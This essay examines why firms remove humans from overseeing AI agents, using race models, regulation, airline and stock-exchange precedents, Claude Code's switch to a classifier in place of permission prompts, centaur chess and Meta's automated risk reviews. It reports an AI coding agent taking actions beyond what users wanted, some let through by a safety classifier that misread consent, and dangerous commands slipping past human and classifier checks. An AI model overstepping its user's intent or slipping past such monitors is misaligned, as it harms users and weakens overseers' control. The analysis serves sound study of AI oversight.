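The disagreement also depends on how much choice developers have. One commenter on Greenblatt's post guessed that the race to build autonomous agents was about 50% due to culture and past decisions, so different beliefs at the leading companies could have led to different products. Another thought that replacing people accounted for more than 99% of AI's value, which would leave little room for choice. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that companies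 build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. None of this measures how much a company would lose by building something else.

Delay is more clearly valuable if a government uses it to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the simple model, a growth gap of 20 points reduces overseen firms from half of an industry to 20% in seven years, while a gap of one point leaves them with 48%. With the smaller gap, almost half the industry would already comply when a legislature wanted to require oversight, and those firms would have trained staff and a commercial interest in making their rivals comply too.

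Even a law might provide only a delay. Douglas thinks that red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He also warns against treating competition as the whole problem, because people can use technology in self-destructive ways even when no rival forces them to. If AI improves very quickly, people may stop adding anything to its decisions long before slower growth would have driven out the firms that employ them. In that case, cutting the growth gap to one point would provide far less than 460 years of delay.

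### Whether people should be removed

Hendrycks predicts that people will leave the loop, but he hopes to prevent it. He is alarmed by technologists who welcome AI as humanity's successor, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has written that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" and that this is okay. Hendrycks thinks such people confuse evolution with progress. Evolution has also produced parasites, wasteful arms races and an appetite for sugar that makes people ill.

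Hendrycks also argues that even people who welcome a future run by AI have a reason not to hurry. That future would lose at most a few colonised galaxies for each year of delay, which he considers negligible compared with the chance that rushing would ruin it.

Evidence about growth rates and costs only helps predict whether companies will remove people. If the selection argument is right, even executives who want people in charge will remove them or lose ground to companies that do. Whether companies should remove people depends on what each human step achieves and who would answer for the decision without it. Someone could reasonably want to stop having a clerk check invoices because her false alarms cost more than the errors she catches, and still insist that people decide which agents may spend the company's money.

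## The case for keeping humans in place by law and agreement

A firm that spends a cent of every sales dollar on human oversight grows more slowly than rivals that spend nothing, and it may eventually lose its market. If a law makes every firm spend that cent, none can get ahead by dropping oversight, so oversight can last even if it never pays for itself. People who want to keep humans in place by law therefore worry less about how much oversight costs than about whether every competitor has to pay for it.

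### Losses that fall on other people

A check can be worth its cost to society even when no firm would choose it, because the break-even condition includes only the firm's own losses. Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. With the better invoice agent, the company drops its $10 check because the check saves it only $2 per invoice. Suppose each error costs the suppliers $3,000 on top of the company's own $500. The check would then save the company and its suppliers a combined $14 per invoice, so dropping it leaves them a combined $4 worse off on each one.

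Liability makes the company bear more of the loss. If it had to compensate its suppliers in full, it would lose $3,500 per error and would keep the clerk without anyone ordering it to. In practice, some suppliers won't notice the error and others won't think it worth suing over. If the company ends up paying for only a quarter of the outside losses, the check is worth $5 to it and it still lets the clerk go. With these numbers, the company keeps her only if it has to pay for at least two thirds of the outside losses. Liability also works badly against a company that would go bankrupt before it finished paying.

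Under a mandate, the company has to check its invoices whether or not anyone would have sued, but it also has to keep checking after the checks stop being worth their cost. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, a check that costs $10 would save only $2.80 in total for everyone affected. A fully liable company would then drop the check, while a company under a mandate would have to continue until the legislature changed the law.

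Competition can distort firms' decisions even when they bear the losses they should. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release an AI product and finds that they may release too early in order to be first, even when the release date that maximises their joint profits is also best for society. Each firm would rather wait if the others did too, but a lawsuit after the fact doesn't assure it that they will.

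### A race that both sides would like to slow

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *h* if a rival wins safely, where *h* is the enmity between the teams.

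Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all the teams have chosen the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *s* × *h*, so the cut gains the team *ε* × *s* × *h*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins now its AI will be slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

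*s* = *μ*/(*h* × *n*)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and two bitter rivals (*h* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two rivals halve their enmity, both choose full safety.

The same model can be used to work out what restraint is worth to a team. These figures are for the two bitter rivals:

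| | Chance of disaster | Careful team's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose freely | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One takes full precautions, rival doesn't react | 44% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| One takes full precautions, rival reacts | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| A rule makes both take full precautions | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A binding rule doubles both teams' payoffs. A team that takes full precautions alone halves its own payoff if its rival doesn't react. If the rival does react, it also becomes more careful, because it no longer has to take such large risks to win. Public restraint can therefore be worthwhile without a law, but only if the rival believes it will last. Once the rival has become more careful, the first team could raise its payoff from 0.33 to about 0.43 by quietly breaking its promise. Cheating on the binding rule would raise a team's payoff only from 0.50 to 0.54, so a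 modest but certain penalty would be enough to deter it.

This describes AI developers or armies better than invoice companies, which can share a market and rarely destroy one another by making a mistake. There is some evidence that people in a race behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier actions, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

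Enforcing a rule requires inspections, which may reveal how capable each team is. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. For the two bitter rivals, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) identifies an opposing effect, in which teams that learn they are far apart compete less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises the result: publishing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

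Firms also need to know when a rival has stopped. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote them and model two such firms. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and the danger is high enough, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses, so liability could help an agreement hold.

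### One rule for every lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a common rule with voluntary restraint in a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the largest commercial prize. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

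Labs race in this model because each bears only part of the hazard it creates and each wants the prize. Gan removes these two causes one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. The prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Liability could at best make each lab bear the whole hazard it creates, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue. But the model can't establish that the prize matters this much, because Gan took the speed and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

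The model is also a reason to doubt agreements that cover safety work but don't limit the speed of development. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, although the audits could still lower the risk. In the model, even requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would only cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%.

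### When firms spend safety gains on speed

Cheaper safety can fail to reduce risk because firms may respond to it by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose the invoice company lets its agent pay only bills under $1,000, since the clerk can't check larger ones carefully enough. Then a new tool halves the number of errors that get past her, and the company raises the limit to $10,000. If the average loss per error triples, the company and its suppliers lose 50% more than before.

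Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues of how safety breakthroughs affect competing firms. Firms trade safety against performance, and a breakthrough lets them have more of either. A firm that had been holding back for safety's sake may use the breakthrough to increase performance and beat its rivals, and this competition can wipe out the whole safety benefit. A firm already at maximum performance can't do this, so the breakthrough makes its AI safer. Small improvements therefore help most when firms are reckless, while only large improvements are sure to lower total risk when firms are fairly careful.

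Total risk could rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the possibility more weight in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing for a risky technology. In their model, making the most powerful version safer can tempt a state to use it instead of a weaker version that it understands better.

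A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that risk compensation applied to AI, because developers weren't showing "meaningful restraint". If so, making safety easier is simply good. The objection is weaker for ordinary companies, many of which do show restraint. A bank that won't let an agent move money without approval is giving up speed for safety, and it may give up less speed when approval gets quicker.

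Jensen and colleagues studied a related case, in which computing power gets cheaper and firms can use it for either safety or performance. In their model, using 1% more computing power for safety raises safety by *α* percent, using 1% more for performance raises performance by *β* percent, and a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by *θ* percent. If a firm increases both uses by 1%, safety changes by about *α* − *θ* × *β* percent. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical competitors less safe when *θ* × *β* is greater than *α*. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the version here matches its equations and formal claim.) For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, doubling both uses cuts safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, by about 16%.

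A firm can use an AI critic for safety or, if the critic can also train a better agent, for speed, just as it can with cheap computing power. A law could limit risk compensation by restricting how firms use the saving, for instance by capping the payments an agent may make without approval. If the law only required a clerk, the company in the example could still raise its limit to $10,000.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

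Airlines compete hard on price, yet large passenger jets still carry at least two pilots. According to EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which could lead to flights with only one pilot on board. EASA asked whether such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. In June 2025, after a project that began in 2021, it concluded that this "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as AINonline reported in *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025).

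The law is the main reason planes still have a second pilot, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove one. A company that replaces its invoice clerk doesn't have to prove anything to a regulator. The law also affects what manufacturers develop. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulatory support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay at the research stage for some years.

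Pilots' unions helped bring about the European regulator's pause on single-pilot certification. afm.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that the pause followed strong opposition from the unions, and also mentions concerns about workload, monitoring the lone pilot's health, and emergencies. The unions' influence is hard to separate from the safety evidence, but an earlier case suggests that the evidence matters more. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit of new jets. In 1981 a presidential task force found that two people could fly them safely, and the third crew position disappeared.

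Speed, customers and liability also favour keeping the second pilot. The second pilot works alongside the first, so the plane doesn't have to wait. Passengers notice crashes, and airlines have to compensate victims' families. But if a manufacturer shows that one pilot is as safe as two, the regulator no longer has a reason under its own test to require the second.

### Why stock exchanges stopped matching orders by hand

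A person called a specialist used to run the market in each stock on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, matching buyers with sellers. Electronic rivals could match them in a fraction of a second. For years, American rules protected the floor by barring other markets from trading at worse prices than the floor offered, even though a trader who wanted the floor's price had to wait for the specialist. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that protected only prices at which a computer could trade immediately.

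The exchange automated most of its trading soon afterwards. The commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the average time to fill a small order there fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%. It lost this share despite automating, so slow specialists can't have been its only weakness. People still help run the opening and closing auctions, but when the pandemic closed the floor for two months in 2020, trading continued without them.

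The specialists were removed mainly because they were too slow. A price can change in ten seconds, and investors could send their orders elsewhere. The law shielded the specialists from that pressure until it changed. The floor's traders had no union, but until 2006 they had stronger protection because members owned the exchange. Liability gave little reason to keep the specialists, because a computer can follow a rule such as "best price first" at least as reliably as a person.

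The two cases support the view that law can keep humans in place, but they also show that the burden of doing so still matters. The rule protecting the second pilot's job is fairly easy to keep because it adds wages but no delay. Protecting the specialists made every trader wait, and the regulator eventually stopped doing it.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has passed a general mandate for human oversight, but it doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to apply in August 2026 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and in August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, and came into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the AI Act's approach to oversight suits agents,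 which companies buy to do work with little human involvement.

International agreement is further off. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On November 21, the states agreed to spend two years developing rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty.

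This is roughly what the race models predict. The countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons are also the ones whose agreement matters most, and enmity between some of them is high. If only the other 100 countries signed a treaty, the signatories would be like the careful team whose rival doesn't react.

### Cheap checks and rules that last

Companies have an incentive to evade costly rules. A company can move its invoice processing to a country without such rules, and Jensen and colleagues point out that governments have an incentive to regulate too little so that their own firms can outcompete foreign ones. A company can also comply in name only, by hiring a clerk and giving her 72 seconds per invoice. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit but can't tell by looking whether a clerk is reading the invoices. Fudenberg and Koh mention another worry among critics, that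 rules on AI might mainly protect the firms that already dominate the market. A large company can spread the expense of compliance over more customers than a new one can.

Cheaper oversight makes each of these problems smaller. Suppose a law requires a $10 check on each invoice, and each check prevents only $1 of the company's own losses. A company with 1.2 million invoices a year gains $10.8 million by evading the law. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught each year, only a fine above $108 million will deter it. If better tools cut the cost of the check to $1.50, the company gains only $600,000 by evading the law, and a fine above $6 million is enough. Inspectors would still have to test whether the faster check catches errors, perhaps by planting some. The cheaper rule would also be easier to pass, because it would put firms at less of a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

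Requiring companies to keep humans in place also gives them a reason to make oversight cheaper. A company that can dismiss its clerk has little reason to buy software that makes her faster, but if the law requires it to keep her, the same software saves it $8.50 on every invoice.

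## Are humans removed because they cost too much or because they add too little?

A law can require a company to keep an invoice clerk who checks an AI agent's work, but it can't make her checks useful. If the company is free to choose, it compares what her checks cost with what they save. It may let her go because they cost too much or save too little. Her checks save less when the agent makes fewer errors, when she misses more of them, or when a program catches them before she does.

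Cutting the reviewer's check from ten minutes to 90 seconds lowers its cost, but this can save her job only if she still improves the result.

### Why Claude Code stopped asking

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. On August 14, Anthropic switched new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the commands instead. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

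Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans take longer to read than commands, so people who only wanted to save time would have stopped reading plans first. Users seem to have given their attention to the decisions where their opinion mattered more, although some may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, without having found a mistake.

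Many users had also avoided the prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all of them, with no other check in their place. 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Reading prompts can't have been the main expense. At five seconds each and $60 an hour, reading a hundred prompts a day would cost about $8. The bigger loss comes from waiting, because the agent does nothing until somebody answers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic's website, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. A prompt at 10:05 could have stopped it for the whole night.

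### What the testers caught

Anthropic also measured how often people stopped dangerous commands when prompted for permission. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

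Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of this table follows from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They would have stopped about 16 if they and the classifier had missed commands independently of each other. The commands that fooled the classifier were also unusually good at fooling people, so this result doesn't support the idea that people and AI make a good team because they have different weaknesses.

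The break-even condition shows that a human check is worth much less once the classifier is running. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a prompt takes five seconds, or about eight cents of paid time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is worth that money if each one would cost more than about $610. With the classifier already running, the reviewer catches only 6 more of 1,053 dangerous commands, so the loss has to exceed $14,600. This is because the classifier has already caught nearly everything the testers would have caught, not because they got worse at reviewing. To break even at $610 again, they would have to answer each prompt in a fifth of a second.

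Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent, and customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, though this may be partly because the keenest developers are the most likely to turn it on.

The test has limits too. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the evaluation was about. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would stop 41%, less than half as many as the classifier.

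The classifier does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so some people do read their prompts. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

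There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the one with testers because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

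Both reasons applied. Approving commands took too much time and attention, and it stopped too few of the dangerous ones. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, because repeated approval wore down their attention. Showing them fewer prompts would probably have helped, but even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. A tool that only halved the time needed to read a prompt would have changed very little, because the agent would still have waited for an answer and most of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

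### Experienced users interrupt more

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. A user can also let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong, which puts the person on the loop instead of in it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move in this direction as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

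Interruptions did not fall, which suggests that users were not simply giving up on oversight. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, and uses this to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It says such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. And nobody counted the mistakes users let pass, so a higher rate of interruptions doesn't establish that users caught a larger share of mistakes.

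Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply technical context Claude lacked or to correct it. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

This kind of oversight slows work less than approval because the agent doesn't wait, but somebody has to be watching. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. Nobody was awake to interrupt the agent that worked until 5 a.m. On Anthropic's wider platform, where businesses build their own agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These are upper estimates because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

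### Better than either alone

A person may do much better with an AI's help and still add nothing to the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate the two comparisons. Let *P*(H) be how well the person does alone, *P*(A) how well the AI does alone, and *P*(H+A) how well they do together. The AI has helped the person if

*P*(H+A) − *P*(H) > 0

but the pair shows complementarity only if

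*P*(H+A) − max{*P*(H), *P*(A)} > 0

Suppose a command in the Claude Code test stops whenever either the tester or the classifier objects. Together they would catch 89.6% of the dangerous commands, which is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone and 0.6 points more than the classifier alone. An experiment that compared the team only with the testers would have made teaming up look like a large improvement.

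*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This finding is dated, because the AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's. A combination can also succeed even if the average one doesn't. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) cites work by Orfanoudaki and colleagues in which an algorithm combined with experts' intuition beat both the best algorithm and the best experts.

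Medical trials often compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, but leave out the AI working alone. The Swedish mammography trial compared radiologists with and without AI support, but no group of women had their mammograms read only by the AI, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment compared all the options and found that people improved the AI's accuracy, but by less than two percentage points. The gain depended on asking them only about cases where the AI was unsure.

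### When people stopped helping at chess

Chess shows how complementarity can disappear as a machine improves. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. Centaurs consistently took first place, even though the programs were already stronger than any human (Shoresh and Loewenstein, *Modeling the Centaur*, 2024). The former world champion Garry Kasparov, who had introduced human–computer chess in 1998, concluded from such events in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

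Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to see why they worked. They paired Leela, an engine that had learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur. When the two disagreed about a move, a selector chose between them. The pair played 1,000 games against a third program, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

When the partners were about equally strong, knowing their strengths helped a selector more than knowing chess. Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela alone 0.35. With another chess engine as selector, the pair scored up to 0.50. With a selector that had never been taught the rules of chess but had learned from results when to trust each partner, the pair scored 0.54.

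The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same. The pair's advantage over Leela alone shrank, and once the gap between the partners was large, neither selector could produce any advantage. An idealised selector that could simulate the rest of each game still gave the pair a considerable advantage, so even a much weaker partner sometimes had the better move. But this was rare, and the realistic selectors couldn't identify when it happened. The clerk may be in the same position with a very accurate invoice agent. She might be right and the agent wrong a few times a year, with no way for anybody to know which times.

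These were programs, and the idealised selector had information no real team would have. But a similar pattern appears among people in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and may legally consult engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship and then wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) about how little he could still contribute. In 2017 he had beaten the Russian champion with a new move that people and engines had overlooked. By 2023, after neural-network engines became widely available, strong tournaments were ending without a single win. Edwards won only two more games than he lost in his championship final, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

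Correspondence chess gives unusually clean evidence about how much humans add, because delay does almost no harm there. Players had all the time they wanted and still found it hard to improve on the engines. (A draw doesn't prove that the players added nothing, since two perfect players might always draw.) Yet nobody removed them. The championship exists for people to compete in, so the sport's governing body considered a new tiebreak rule to make games more competitive.

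For a while, people found other work on chess teams. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence from Krakowski and colleagues that ordinary chess ability became less important, while skill at choosing and configuring engines became more important. In centaur chess, a person had often decided which engine to follow when two disagreed, but the economist Tyler Cowen reported in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that a program was now doing this job too.

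Ciancarini and Pareschi call a weaker person who can overrule a stronger machine an "asymmetric error channel". The person has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many chances to spoil it. For the invoice clerk, let *f* be the share of correct invoices that she wrongly changes. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her review reduces the total loss only when

*e* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

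Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of an AI agent's invoice errors. If the agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, she can spoil at most one correct invoice in 24 without adding more errors than she removes. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the limit is about one in 250, and at 0.05% it is about one in 2,500. These limits don't depend on the cost of her time, so a tool that only makes her faster can't help her meet them, but one that shows her better evidence might.

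Chess is a poor guide to some other jobs because everything relevant is on the board. The invoice clerk might know that a supplier's warehouse flooded last week, just as many Claude Code users knew something about the project that the agent didn't. Her advantage lasts only until someone gives the agent the same information. Ciancarini and Pareschi also found little research on whether people and today's language models complement each other at chess. Of 84 studies published since 2023, seven tested whether people and AI did better together, and none of those tested a language model.

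### Meta's risk reviews

Meta reduced human review of product changes to release them faster. For years, a product team couldn't release a change until human assessors had considered whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the steps required to address them. The team itself would then confirm that it had taken those steps. People would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

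The documents and insiders suggested that the motive was speed. Product developers could release features sooner, and Meta faced growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said the company judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. A former executive warned that with less scrutiny, more harm would reach the outside world before anyone stopped it.

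Meta disputed the report. Its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, that the system applies them, and that anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said one purpose was to speed things up. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results.

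Within months Meta was also claiming better quality. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the privacy chief for Meta's products, said automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could begin. Meta now wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

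None of these statements includes an error rate for the old or new reviews, so outsiders can't check the claim about accuracy. Software could have cut the hours spent on forms while leaving every decision with a person. Meta used it to cut that work but also removed people from many of the decisions, so it either thought human decisions added little or wasn't willing to wait for them.

Meta's treatment of Europe suggests that it didn't remove human reviewers just because they added too little. An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. If human reviewers had stopped being useful, Meta would have had no more reason to keep them involved in Europe than elsewhere. But the announcement doesn't show how many European reviews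 people still carry out.

Meta has published figures for a different job, deciding which posts break its rules. In tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts and found 10% more real violations, according to a company statement in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now have more trouble getting wrong decisions corrected. These accounts could both be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in a language such as Amharic, and the people who used to fix those mistakes may have lost their jobs.

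### What an accuracy test leaves out

Each of these accuracy tests needs a right answer. Everyone could agree that the command in the Claude Code test was dangerous, and a chess game has a result. Many decisions have no right answer until someone with the right to choose has chosen. When Anthropic classified the reasons Claude Code paused its work and turned to the user, the most common, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one is telling the agent what they want rather than correcting an error.

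The engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed used auto mode for most of their work but kept some decisions for themselves, partly for reasons other than accuracy. Evan Magnussen, who manages a platform team at the health company Garner, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In such cases, he said, "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf." Even a perfect message wouldn't remove that objection, because his correspondents expect to hear from him. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when Claude works on live systems. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which is close to the break-even condition, but he adds that "you're still responsible for what happens."

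A person can therefore contribute authority, values or accountability without making the result more accurate. Authority means that the company or the public has given the person making the decision the right to make it. Values matter when the choice depends on what people care about, such as whether to pay a struggling supplier early. Accountability means that if the decision goes wrong, someone has to explain it and put it right.

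These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they justify fewer human steps than they may seem to. Punishing a clerk for an error she had no chance to spot won't prevent the next one. The company could get more accountability from a manager who decides which suppliers the agent may pay and how much, and who is responsible for the results. Values can be handled in a similar way, with a manager deciding once how to treat struggling suppliers and having the agent follow that policy.

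Some decisions can't go into a policy because they concern one person, such as a welfare office's decision to stop somebody's payments. The recipient may want a person to hear their side even if software would reach the same answer more often. Making that hearing cheaper is valuable because its purpose doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than the software. The welfare office may still cut the hearing to save money, since the office pays for it and the recipient benefits.

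### Telling the two explanations apart

A company's own explanation for removing human reviewers is weak evidence. If it removed them to save money, it still has an incentive to claim that the new system is more accurate, and sometimes that claim will be true. What replaces the reviewers, if anything, is better evidence. Claude Code users who skipped all prompts gave up the check entirely to avoid interruptions, whereas Anthropic replaced the prompts with a classifier that it had measured to catch more. But someone who removes a check without replacing it may also have thought it useless, so the best evidence would include what the check was catching when it was removed.

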